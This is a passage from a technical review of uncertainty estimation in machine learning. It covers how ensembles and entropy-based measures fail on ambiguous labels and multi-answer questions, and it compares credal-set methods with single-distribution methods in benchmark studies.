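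At 95% confidence, the resulting intervals have an average length of at least 0.75 if the true probability is 0.9 for every image, and at least 0.95 if it is 0.5. These lower bounds do not shrink as the number of images grows.

The usual way to avoid this limit is to assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities, or that the probability follows a simple formula. If all 10,000 borderline images share one probability, a 95% interval for it is only about 0.9 ± 0.006. Two labels per image also avoid the limit, as Johnson and colleagues proved for two classes.

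Neither remedy solves the problem of the two teams. The narrow interval is valid for the share of 1s in the pool, but it excludes 0, the probability under team B's rule. Barber's wide intervals would often include 0, but their guarantee also covers only new labels from the same process.

### What a prediction implies about its error

The same issue arises for language models when a user's question has several acceptable answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, which has one answer, with that of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, which has several. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's prediction, as in the table for the two teams.

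If every question has exactly one correct answer, a model's entropy is informative about its error. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an error of at least 0.693 nats, whichever answer is right. Low entropy is less conclusive because a model can be confidently wrong, but a well-trained model cannot be confidently wrong often. If its average loss is 0.1 and it assigns at least 99% probability to one answer on 80% of questions, Tomov and colleagues' bound implies that at least 97% of these confident predictions have an error of 0.01 nats or less. Similar reasoning applies to an ensemble, because its mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of its average prediction.

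This connection does not hold for ambiguous questions. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for any prediction over K possible answers, the error is zero if the true distribution equals the prediction, and at least ln K if the true distribution puts all the probability on the answer the model considers least likely. A formula that uses only the prediction gives the same result in both cases. In the two-team example, the first case corresponds to the 90–10 mix and the second to team B's rule.

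Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reliably show that the model is unsure which labelling rule applies, either. Suppose the site trains nine networks on team A's labels and one on team B's. For a borderline image, they give team A's label an average probability of 0.9, and their disagreement, measured by mutual information, is 0.325 nats. If the 90–10 mix applies in use, the average is exactly right and the high disagreement is a false alarm. If team B's rule applies, the log loss is 2.303 nats, but the disagreement is still 0.325 nats.

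These propositions show what could happen but don't establish how often it does. Entropy could still work well when nearly all the questions in a collection have one answer. But the propositions imply that a developer needs outside evidence about how ambiguous the questions are before treating entropy as a measure of error.

### Content or preference

When all the labels come from one source, it is hard to separate even the content of the inputs from the source's habits. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in film in *Seeking Universal Shot Language Understanding Solutions*. They combined about 490,000 labelled questions from 11 datasets, in which people had described shots by their framing, lighting or camera movement. Teams differ on whether to call a borderline framing a "medium shot" or a "medium long shot". Some category lists also lack labels that others include,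 so annotators must choose a neighbouring one.

Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues model the probability of a label as

P(label | shot, source) ∝ exp(content score + source preference)

for the labels that the source offers. The content score measures how well the label fits the shot, and the source preference measures how much the source favours that label regardless of the shot.

With only one source, raising one of these two terms and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Suppose a source labels 80% of a certain kind of shot "medium" and 20% "medium long". The natural logarithm of that ratio is ln 4, or about 1.39. The shots may fit "medium" better by 1.39 while the source has no preference, or they may fit both labels equally well while the source favours "medium" by 1.39. Both explanations predict the same labels, so no amount of data from this source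 can separate them.

A second source helps if it uses the same two labels for similar shots. If it splits the shots evenly between them, the logarithm of its label ratio is zero. The content score is the same for both sources and cancels in the subtraction, so the difference of 1.39 must come from their preferences. This comparison does not show which source, if either, is neutral, because both could favour "medium", one more strongly than the other.

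The comparison also requires knowing which source gave each label. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues argue that even training on pooled labels without source names dilutes extreme preferences, provided that a shot's content is a poor guide to which source labelled it. The model then learns the content score plus a blend of the sources' preferences. But the blend depends on the mix of sources, so there is little dilution when one team supplies 90% of the labels, as on the photo site.

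In their experiments, a model trained on 4,000 examples from many sources averaged 58.5% accuracy, against 49.2% for one trained on about 4,000 examples mainly from a single dataset. However, the varied set also covered more kinds of question, so the gain is not clear evidence that the preferences cancelled out.

### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that widely used estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". They distinguish five reasons why a prediction may differ from the truth. The last column applies their list to the photo site under team B's rule.

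| Source of uncertainty | Meaning | Size in the two-team example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best available model cannot match the training distribution | None |
| Estimation bias | Limited data and restraints on fitting push trained models away from the best one in a consistent direction | Close to zero |
| Data uncertainty | Another training set of the same size would give a different model | About 0.003 |
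| Procedural uncertainty | Another random start or order of examples would give a different model | Close to zero |
| Distributional uncertainty | Inputs or labels in use follow a different distribution | A shift from 0.9 to 0 |

The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so their disagreement captures only procedural uncertainty, which comes from randomness in training. It misses the uncertainty that comes from which dataset was drawn. To measure how much it misses, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from an artificial curve and trained networks on each from 10 random starts. Predictions varied more across these networks than within an ordinary ensemble of ten. Other methods, including Bayesian ones and bootstrapping, also gave estimates below this reference.

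Bias is a bigger problem, because the standard estimates omit it and partly count it as noise. When a network predicts both a number and its noise variance, the variance it learns includes the squared error of its prediction. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predictions are off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of 0.26. Jiménez and colleagues saw this where their curve changed too quickly for the networks to fit. The data there had almost no noise, but the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was high and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low.

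The two teams produce the same pattern without any bias in the fit. Repeating the reference experiment would not reveal the teams, because every new dataset would come from the same two and every network would again predict about 0.9.

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, checking separately for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge, and combining several methods. On the photo site, the prediction of 0.9 would match held-out data from the same pool, and methods that all ignore the source would agree. Only expert knowledge of how the teams worked could help. Treating the estimate as a lower bound can also fail for an ensemble's average prediction. With nine networks trained on team A's labels and one on team B's, the epistemic estimate is 0.325 nats, but the average prediction has no error if the mix of rules stays the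 same.

### Replies to the charge of incompleteness

One reply to the critics is that the mutual information estimate, as Bickford Smith and colleagues stress, estimates only how much entropy further data would remove, and was never designed to measure what the critics want from it. By that standard, the near-zero value on the photo site is correct, because more labels from the two teams would leave the prediction at 0.9. It would tell a manager deciding whether to buy another 10,000 such labels that they are not worth the money.

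This defends the formula but not its use as a measure of trustworthiness. Bickford Smith and colleagues themselves distinguish between the process that generates the training data and the reference used to judge the model, which may be a person, a sensor or a program. They warn that a model's own uncertainty cannot, in general, replace checking the model against that reference. In the two-team example, the data-generating process and the reference differ.

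Hoarau replies to Jiménez and colleagues that second-order models "locally can" be trusted if they are epistemically calibrated. They disagree partly about what to compare a prediction with. Jiménez and colleagues use the true probability for each input, which nobody observes, while Hoarau uses the frequency of labels among all inputs that receive the same second-order output, which one can count.

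For each group of inputs, Hoarau's test compares the variance of the ensemble members' predictions with their average squared distance from the observed frequency. If half the members predict 0.85 and half predict 0.95, the variance is 0.0025. The model passes if the observed frequency is 0.9, because the average squared distance is also 0.0025. If the observed frequency is 0.8, that distance rises to 0.0125 and the model fails.

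The photo site's ensemble passes on test labels from the pool, since all its members predict 0.9 and 90% of the labels are 1. It fails on borderline images labelled by team B, where the squared distance is 0.81 but the variance is close to zero. The test is therefore valuable, but passing it justifies trust in the model only for labels from the same source as the test labels. Jiménez and colleagues' main claim still holds, because only labels from outside the pool reveal the failure.

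### Making the source visible

The simplest remedy is to store the name of the team or the guideline it followed with every label. A network that receives this name as an input will learn to predict 1 for team A and 0 for team B. Because the site assigned images at random, the difference must come from the teams. If team A had labelled holiday photographs and team B news photographs, the difference could also come from the images.

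Having both teams label some of the same images removes that doubt. The next table compares three explanations for why 90% of the labels in a group of similar images are 1, and gives the chance under each that two labels for the same image agree.

| Explanation | Two random annotators from the pool | Two people from one team | One person from each team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator answers 1 with probability 0.9 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
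| The teams follow opposite rules | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Images differ in ways the model misses | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Interpreting the agreement rates requires the team names, because pairs from random annotators cannot distinguish the first two explanations and pairs from one team cannot distinguish the last two.

Having both teams label a small set of the same images is often enough to reveal that they disagree. If 5% of all images are borderline and the teams always disagree on them, 100 randomly chosen images have a more than 99% chance of including at least one disagreement. If only 1% are borderline, the chance drops to 63%, and it takes about 300 images to reach 95%. The site can use fewer images by choosing ones for which the model's prediction is well away from 0 and 1, since the teams are more likely to disagree on those, even if the model's uncertainty estimate wrongly attributes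 the disagreement to noise.

A credal set spanned by the labellers, like Venkatesh and colleagues', would contain both teams' rules, so the probability of "unsafe" for a borderline image could be anything from 0 to 1. A credal label built from pooled votes would give a narrower range. For example, Wang and Chau's construction would turn a 90% share of votes for "unsafe" into a probability of at least 0.9, which excludes team B's rule.

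If the names are lost and nobody can relabel the images, the site has to state an assumption. It might estimate that team B's rule will apply to between 10% and 40% of borderline images in use. The probability of "unsafe" then lies between 0.6 and 0.9. This range is only as reliable as the estimate, but other people can see the estimate and challenge it. If the site reported only 0.9, it would be assuming, without saying so, that its users are divided in the same proportions as its annotators.

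## What tests of standard estimates on ambiguous data show

The photo site is an invented case, designed to make an ensemble fail. Researchers have also tested uncertainty estimates on trained models. In some tests they corrupt the training labels by a known amount, and in others they ask a finished model questions that have more than one good answer.

### Raising the noise rate

If aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) tested this in two ways. They shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels and left the images unchanged, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate. They also trained networks on as little as 1% of the data, which should raise only the epistemic estimate.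 The table shows how strongly the rise in each estimate correlated with the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Aleatoric, more noise | Epistemic, more noise | Aleatoric, less data | Epistemic, less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From scratch | 0.93 | 0.31 | −0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Networks trained from scratch came fairly close to the ideal when the labels were noisy. But their aleatoric estimate fell when data were scarce, presumably because each network memorised its few images and became confident. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose whenever accuracy fell, whatever the cause.

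Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, also found that pretraining matters. They replaced 10% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and measured how much a Bayesian network's mutual information estimate changed for every 1% rise in its aleatoric estimate. The change was at most 0.04% when they trained the whole network, but between 0.7% and 1.8% when they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian output stage on top. They suggest that the frozen part's features were not trained to produce sensible variances.

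*Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which researchers swapped up to 50% of the "cat" and "dog" labels in CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell and the average aleatoric estimate rose, while the average epistemic estimate stayed about the same, dipping slightly at high noise rates. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information about which of the two animals an image shows, yet the epistemic estimate was no higher than with the original labels.

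Label noise in some classes can also raise uncertainty in others. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), networks sorted simulated DNA sequences by the protein that binds to them. Swapping 15% of the labels of two proteins raised uncertainty 16- to 64-fold for those two classes and roughly fourfold for classes whose labels were all correct. This may be because all classes share the network's early filters, but the experiments could not confirm it.

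Most of these tests count a flat epistemic estimate as a success because they treat noise as part of what the network should predict. For a user who wants the true class, the same result can be a failure, as it was on the photo site. If someone replaces half the labels in a ten-class dataset with random ones, a network that learns the recorded labels perfectly gives the correct class of a clear image a probability of only 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, which is an error of 0.60 nats. The epistemic estimate still stays near zero.

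### Tissue images with exact labels

The effect of wrong labels is hard to measure on real medical images because nobody has a perfect set of labels to compare them with. Franzen, Winklmayr and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Arctique* by creating 50,000 artificial microscope images of colon tissue with 3D graphics software. The software places every cell, so it also supplies each cell's exact outline and type.

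In one study, researchers trained networks to mark cells pixel by pixel. They corrupted the training labels by giving randomly chosen cells the wrong type in one test, and by shifting, resizing, deforming or deleting the outlines of randomly chosen cells in another. They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, averaging over altered copies of each image, and the highest probability from a single network. As the noise rate rose, accuracy fell and total uncertainty rose for all four methods. In the three methods that can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, most of the uncertainty was aleatoric.

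The exact labels also show where the estimates fail. Networks trained with missing outlines often overlooked the unlabelled cells, but their uncertainty was high there, so a pathologist could use an uncertainty map to look for gaps in the annotation. In crowded regions, though, the networks wrongly merged neighbouring cells, and the maps did not show high uncertainty at these errors.

Franzen and colleagues corrupted cell labels at random, but they acknowledge that human annotators are more likely to miss faint cells. If annotators consistently leave out faint cells, a network could learn to confidently classify them as background. Random deletion is an easier test, because the training set still contains correct labels for similar cells.

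A test with altered images produced similar false confidence. When Franzen and colleagues added more blood cells to the test images, the networks mistook them for eosinophils, a type of white blood cell that also looks red after staining. Accuracy fell considerably, but the ensemble's uncertainty also fell slightly.

### Why the two estimates rise together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared aleatoric and epistemic estimates image by image for twelve methods on ImageNet, whereas noise tests usually compare averages over a whole test set. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, so images with a high aleatoric estimate usually had a high epistemic estimate too.

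Some of this correlation is justified, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network has less evidence about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. In reply, de Jong and colleagues prove that if the true uncertainties are correlated, valid estimates of them must be correlated too. So a high correlation does not prove that the estimates have failed, but the theorem does not explain a correlation as high as 0.78.

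This is partly because both estimates come from the same probabilities. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and on each of two images, one member's raw score for "cat" relative to "dog" is one point higher than the other member's.

| Image | Relative raw scores | Probabilities of "cat" | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.663 | 0.030 |
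| Clear | 4.5 and 3.5 | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.096 | 0.002 |

Converting raw scores to probabilities compresses differences near 0 and 1, so the same disagreement in raw scores produces an epistemic estimate about 14 times as high for the unclear image as for the clear one.

Label noise doesn't necessarily have this effect on a learner that only counts labels. Toure and Stephens show that the mutual information estimate is approximately the sum, over classes, of the variance of the predicted probability divided by twice its mean. If a learner has seen 100 similar images, the variance of its estimated share is 0.0009 when the true share is 0.9 and 0.0025 when it is 0.5. The formula gives 0.005 nats in both cases, because dividing by the means offsets the larger variance. An estimate based on variance alone would be nearly three times as large for a true share of 0.5 as for 0.9.

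At very high noise rates, the epistemic estimate can fall, because ensemble members that all predict an even split agree with each other. De Jong and colleagues saw such a drop when they shuffled all the labels.

Noise can also increase a model's actual ignorance. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), a model had to infer a rule from examples in its prompt, each with two input numbers and a result. When the researchers replaced some of the results with random numbers, both estimates rose. This is reasonable because the prompt then contained fewer reliable examples.

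The aleatoric estimate is also a poor guide to human disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues compared each method's uncertainty scores with the entropy of several annotators' labels for the same ImageNet images. Even with the best-performing score for each method, almost all the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46.

### Questions with several correct answers

Tests on language models usually vary the questions and leave the training data unchanged. Ambiguity in a question is different from ambiguity in the training data, since a model trained on perfectly consistent text can still be asked a question with three correct answers.

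Tomov and colleagues proved that when questions are ambiguous, a prediction's error cannot be determined from the prediction itself. To measure the practical effect, they built two datasets, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553. For each acceptable answer, they counted how often it appears in Wikipedia alongside keywords from the question, and used another model to check that the passage states the fact. For a question asking for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the reference distribution is 0.67 and 0.33. They measured a model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the distribution of the model's sampled answers.

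The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without instruction training. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, quiz questions that they treated as having one answer each. The table gives the chance that, given two questions, a method assigns more uncertainty to the one with the larger error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
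|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Small network reading internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |

For the most ambiguous questions, some scores fell below 0.5, meaning that higher uncertainty tended to go with a smaller error. Across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the score for entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. A small model's answers vary mostly because it hasn't learned the answer, whereas a larger model's answers may vary because it has learned several.

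### Word counts as a stand-in for truth

The results depend on whether counts of facts in Wikipedia are a good reference. Tomov and colleagues argue that a model with unlimited training data would converge to the distribution in its training text, and that Wikipedia is a reasonable sample of that text. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions and scores. The scores for entropy dropped further when the team allowed for uncertainty in the counts.

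These checks show that the counts are fairly stable, but not that they are the right target. Elsa may get more mentions than Anna because she is the more popular character, but both names are correct. A model that always answers "Elsa" is therefore never wrong, yet its measured error is about 0.9 nats. That figure also depends on the value used in place of zero. The divergence would be infinite if the model gave Anna a probability of zero, so Tomov and colleagues substitute 0.01. Substituting 0.001 would raise the error to about 1.6 nats.

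This matters most for the instruction-trained models, which gave the same answer every time to most questions. But the scores were also low for models without instruction training, whose answers varied more, so the convention cannot explain the whole result. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these distributions as their training data grow.

### Missing knowledge, several answers and unclear questions

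*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids the need for a reference distribution by counting any valid answer as correct. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 539 questions. The first has a single answer. The second asks for any one of several valid answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out details that a person would need to answer it, so a request for clarification counts as correct and a direct answer counts as wrong.

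The tests covered 16 uncertainty methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. Each method's score measures how well it picks out wrong answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
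| Probability of the given answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 averages fell in both harder settings, but for opposite reasons. Having several valid answers inflates uncertainty. For example, a model that knows four equally good answers may give each a probability of 0.25, and a method based on the answer's probability then gives an uncertainty of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, as if the model were unsure. Uncertainty was too low on unclear questions because the models almost never asked for clarification and instead settled on one interpretation and answered consistently. As a result, they were less uncertain about unclear questions than about clear ones they got wrong.

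The decline is less severe than the one Tomov and colleagues found, though the two scales are not directly comparable. Entropy still helps catch wrong answers when a question has several right ones, even if it is a poor measure of distance from a reference distribution. A few methods even did slightly better with several valid answers on two of the five models. Performance again fell in a smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, as the researchers added other sources of uncertainty.

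### Signals that separate ignorance from ambiguity

A model's reaction to a hint about the next word may contain information that its original prediction lacks. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. As a hint, they show the model the text with one of its likely next words added, then present the original text again. They expected the model to copy the hint when it lacks a fact, and to be less influenced by it when it has learned that many continuations are natural.

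The true distribution of the next word is unknown, so the study used a larger model as a substitute. If the larger model was almost certain of the next word, the study classed the smaller model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. The score is the chance that the test ranks a case of missing knowledge above a case in which the larger model was also unsure. For LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, the test scored 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's own entropy. The test scored only 0.61 when the smaller model had 30 billion parameters. On Pythia, another family of models, it scored 0.53 to 0.54, little better than chance.

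Simple classifiers that use LLaMA's internal activations did much better, with scores of 0.93 to 0.94 on Wikipedia text and about 0.8 on computer code. But this test left out cases between the two categories, and including them in one experiment lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75%. The classifiers also learn to predict when a larger model will be confident, so a fact that neither model has learned counts as unknowable.

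It is unclear how well hints work for whole questions. Tomov and colleagues tested a related method, which measures how much a model changes its answer when the prompt includes another answer. It scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA*.

Another approach is to estimate ambiguity separately. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one model to predict whether a question is ambiguous and used its output to adjust another model's prediction of whether an answer is wrong. With the language model Qwen3-14B and entropy as the uncertainty measure, one version of the method raised the rejection score from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, the dataset from which Tomov and colleagues built AmbigQA*. On TriviaQA, the score rose from 0.641 to 0.759.

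The gains may not come from ambiguity alone. True ambiguity labels raised the same two scores only to 0.471 and 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a predicted probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. But for the hint-based method on TriviaQA, predicted ambiguity raised the score from 0.204 to 0.568 while the true labels did not help, so the predictor had probably learned something else about which answers were wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions used for the final scores, which may have made the gains look larger.

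Ambiguity is still hard to detect. The predictor's chance of ranking an ambiguous question above a clear one was about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors should compare the different readings of a question, whereas many compare a model's answers to those readings. A model asked when *The Office* ended might have learned only the date for the US series and give it for the UK series as well, which would hide the ambiguity. Comparing the readings without answering them raised the average detection score on three datasets only slightly, from 0.609 to 0.633, but needed far less computation.

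### The missing test of unrecorded label sources

None of these experiments varies a label source that the dataset fails to record. The cat-and-dog swap comes closest, because a training set with 10% random swaps looks the same as one where a second team labelled a random 10% of the images and always reversed the two names. The epistemic estimate should therefore stay flat in that case too. But the swap experiment does not test cases where two teams disagree only on borderline images, or where each team labels a different kind of picture.

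Researchers could test this directly by having two groups of people label the same few thousand images under different guidelines. They could mix the labels in ratios from 50–50 to 99–1, remove the group names, train standard methods on each mix, and compare each method's epistemic estimate with its error under each guideline. On images where the groups always disagree, a well-fitted network's error under the minority's guideline would grow from 0.69 nats at 50–50 to 4.6 nats at 99–1. If the argument about the photo site is right, an ensemble's epistemic estimate would stay near zero at every ratio. Training the same networks with the group name as an extra input would show how much of the error comes from removing the names.

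## Whether sets serve better than single distributions in use

Standard uncertainty estimates often fail on ambiguous data, but this doesn't show that sets of distributions would do better. A fair test gives both kinds of method the same annotations and compares the results for users, such as how many answers are correct, how accurate the probabilities are, or how well each method selects cases to pass to a person.

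### The two-headed classifier on human votes

Wang and Chau trained their two-headed classifier and six other methods on the votes in CIFAR-10H. The six used the vote shares as soft labels, while the two-headed classifier used credal labels built from the same shares. All seven used the same type of network, and the results are averages over ten random seeds. The test images were 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10's usual training set.

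The last column of the table scores selective classification. The model declines more and more images, starting with those that have the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over the share declined. For a model that is right 87% of the time, declining images at random would score 87.0%, and declining every error first would score about 99.1%.

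| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Selective classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed classifier | 87.0% | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87.0% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Laplace approximation | 87.0% | 6.6% | 95.9% |
| DAPPr | 86.6% | 6.9% | 97.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.6% | 0.9% | 96.6% |
| Evidential network | 85.0% | 9.5% | 96.7% |
| Plain network with Decali | 84.3% | 1.0% | 94.9% |

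DAPPr, like an evidential network, outputs a Dirichlet distribution. Decali takes an ordinary trained network and computes how far each class's probability could move while the model still fits the training data reasonably well. Decali's accuracy and calibration error come from the unaltered network, so they are also a plain network's results with soft labels.

The two-headed classifier matched the ensemble's accuracy with one training run instead of five, and its probabilities were better calibrated. Its lead in selective classification was statistically significant but only 0.2 points. The Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method that starts from an ordinary network trained on soft labels, also reached 87.0% accuracy, so credal labels are not needed to reach that level.

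Results were mixed on two smaller datasets. On MiceBone, scans of mouse bone labelled by four annotators, the two-headed classifier had a calibration error of 2.7%, compared with 5.8% for the plain network, and their accuracies were similar. On TreeVersity, a set of plant photographs, the plain network was slightly better on both measures, with 86.9% accuracy and a 2.3% calibration error, compared with 86.2% and 2.5% for the two-headed classifier. The ensemble's accuracy on TreeVersity was only 75.7%. An ensemble of five networks is rarely so much worse than a single comparable network, so this one was probably poorly trained, and outperforming it is little evidence of a better method.

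Wang and Chau's main result uses a composite score they devised. For each seed, they rescale accuracy, calibration and selective classification so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 100, then average the three. The two-headed classifier came first on all three datasets, but the rescaling can make small differences look large. In one experiment with model-generated labels, the two-headed classifier got a composite score of 94.5 and an evidential network got 1.2, although their accuracies were 95.5% and 93.3% and their selective scores were 99.5% and 99.1%. The evidential network had the highest correlation between uncertainty and loss on MiceBone and TreeVersity, and tied with DAPPr for the highest on CIFAR-10H.

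The comparison lacks an important baseline, a plain network that declines the images with the lowest top probability. Every method declined images by its epistemic estimate. For an ensemble, that estimate leaves out images that its members agree are toss-ups, which a user who wants to avoid errors should also decline. The baseline might work about as well as the two-headed classifier's score, since both reflect the leading class's vote share.

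The experiments also do not test whether the predicted sets contain the human label distribution, and Wang and Chau do not claim that they do. The CIFAR-10H votes cover only the images used for training, so the test images had no vote shares to compare the predictions with.

### How much the midpoint explains

The two-headed classifier's main advantage over the ensemble on CIFAR-10H was calibration. Further experiments with label smoothing suggest that much of this kind of gain can come from averaging the two heads. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.2, the recorded class gets a target probability of 0.82. A plain network that fits these labels reports about 0.82 even for images it almost always gets right. The pessimistic head also aims for 0.82, but the optimistic head aims for 1, so their midpoint is 0.91. This removes half of the artificial doubt, and the calibration errors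 on CIFAR-10 fell by about half:

| Smoothing factor | Plain network | Two-headed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.10 | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.15 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.20 | 16.0% | 7.6% |

Moving a plain network's top probability halfway towards 1 would have a similar effect without any sets. Using held-out images to choose the size of the correction might work better.

The same pattern appeared when a trained "teacher" model supplied the labels. Wang and Chau first flattened the teacher's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by 2.5. On CIFAR-100, with one of three teachers, the plain network then had a calibration error of 27.8%, compared with 10.6% for the two-headed classifier. With the teacher's original probabilities, the plain network had the lower error, at 2.4% against 3.9%. The two-headed classifier was still more accurate, at 77.9%, compared with 74.3% for the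 plain network and 76.2% for the ensemble.

With label smoothing, the two-headed classifier had the best composite score in seven of eight settings, but the ensemble had the better selective score in all eight. Smoothing is a weak test of label ambiguity because it softens every label equally, regardless of how unclear the image is.

Defenders of single distributions can also argue that keeping the votes may matter more than turning them into sets. When Wang and Chau replaced majority labels with vote shares on CIFAR-10H, the plain network's calibration error fell from 9.5% to 1.0%, and its accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.3%. The two-headed classifier was 2.7 points more accurate than the plain network trained on vote shares, but its calibration error was higher.

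### Adding candidates to noisy labels

Data ambiguation, which Lienen and Hüllermeier proposed in 2023, adds candidate classes to labels that look suspicious. They compared it with several simple loss functions and with two more complex methods that train towards single distributions. ELR penalises a network for departing from what it learned early in training, and SOP learns extra parameters that estimate the noise in each image's label. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with artificial noise and with labels from human annotators.

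| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Data ambiguation | ELR | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% random noise | 55.0% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| 75% random noise | 30.0% | 48.1% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| One human label per image | 83.5% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| Majority of three human labels | 88.7% | 91.7% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| A wrong human label wherever one exists | 64.9% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 80.7% |

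Data ambiguation was more accurate with one human label per image than ordinary training was with the majority of three. It also beat SOP on all the human labels. But ELR beat it in every row, so these results are stronger evidence for protecting a network from bad labels than for using sets to do it. They also cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the probabilities or the choice of which images to decline improved.

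### Choosing which examples to label

*Active learning* reduces labelling costs by choosing which examples to label next. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, picks those about which the model is least certain. Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues (2023), in *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning*, used a model that outputs belief functions, with weights on sets of classes as well as on single classes. They scored each example as

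score = λ × imprecision + (1 − λ) × conflict

Imprecision is the sum of each set's weight multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of its size. Conflict resembles entropy and is high when the weights support different answers. Suppose all the weight for one image is on "cat or dog", while the weight for another is half on "cat" and half on "dog". Dividing each set's weight evenly among its members gives 50% for cat in both cases, so uncertainty sampling ranks the two images equally. The first image has an imprecision of 1 and a conflict of 0, and the second has the reverse.

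Hoarau and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so the first image scores 0.2 and the second 0.8. They tested the method on 15 small datasets. Only one, in which crowd workers distinguished two dog breeds, let people give imprecise or uncertain answers. On that dataset, the new method came within 1% of the accuracy reached with the full dataset using 82% fewer labels, while uncertainty sampling did so with 62% fewer. Both methods used the same model and labels, so the saving came from the rule for choosing examples.

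This is good evidence for belief functions, but it comes from 200 examples. The new method beat the runner-up by a statistically significant margin on four of the 15 datasets, and uncertainty sampling was slightly ahead on three. Hoarau and colleagues also chose λ using results on the same datasets. Giving imprecision and conflict equal weight did worse than λ = 0.2, so the best version relied mostly on conflict, which ordinary probabilities can also express.

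### Declining to answer

Belief functions can also help a classifier decide when to abstain. In *Partial-Label Learning with a Reject Option*, Fuchs, Kalinke and Böhm (2024) built a method that uses the candidate sets of the training examples most similar to a new input. It assigns half of each neighbour's weight to that neighbour's candidate set and half to the set of all classes. The method then combines these weights and predicts the leading class only if its belief in that class is higher than the plausibility of every other class.

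Suppose the three nearest neighbours have the labels "cat", "cat or dog" and "cat or frog". The belief in cat is then 0.625, while dog and frog each have a plausibility of 0.25, so the method answers "cat". If all three neighbours had the label "cat or dog", the belief in cat would be 0 and the plausibility of dog would be 1, so the method would abstain. More neighbours with that label would not change the decision. A soft label of (0.5, 0.5) would also make a cautious classifier abstain, so abstaining in this case does not require a set.

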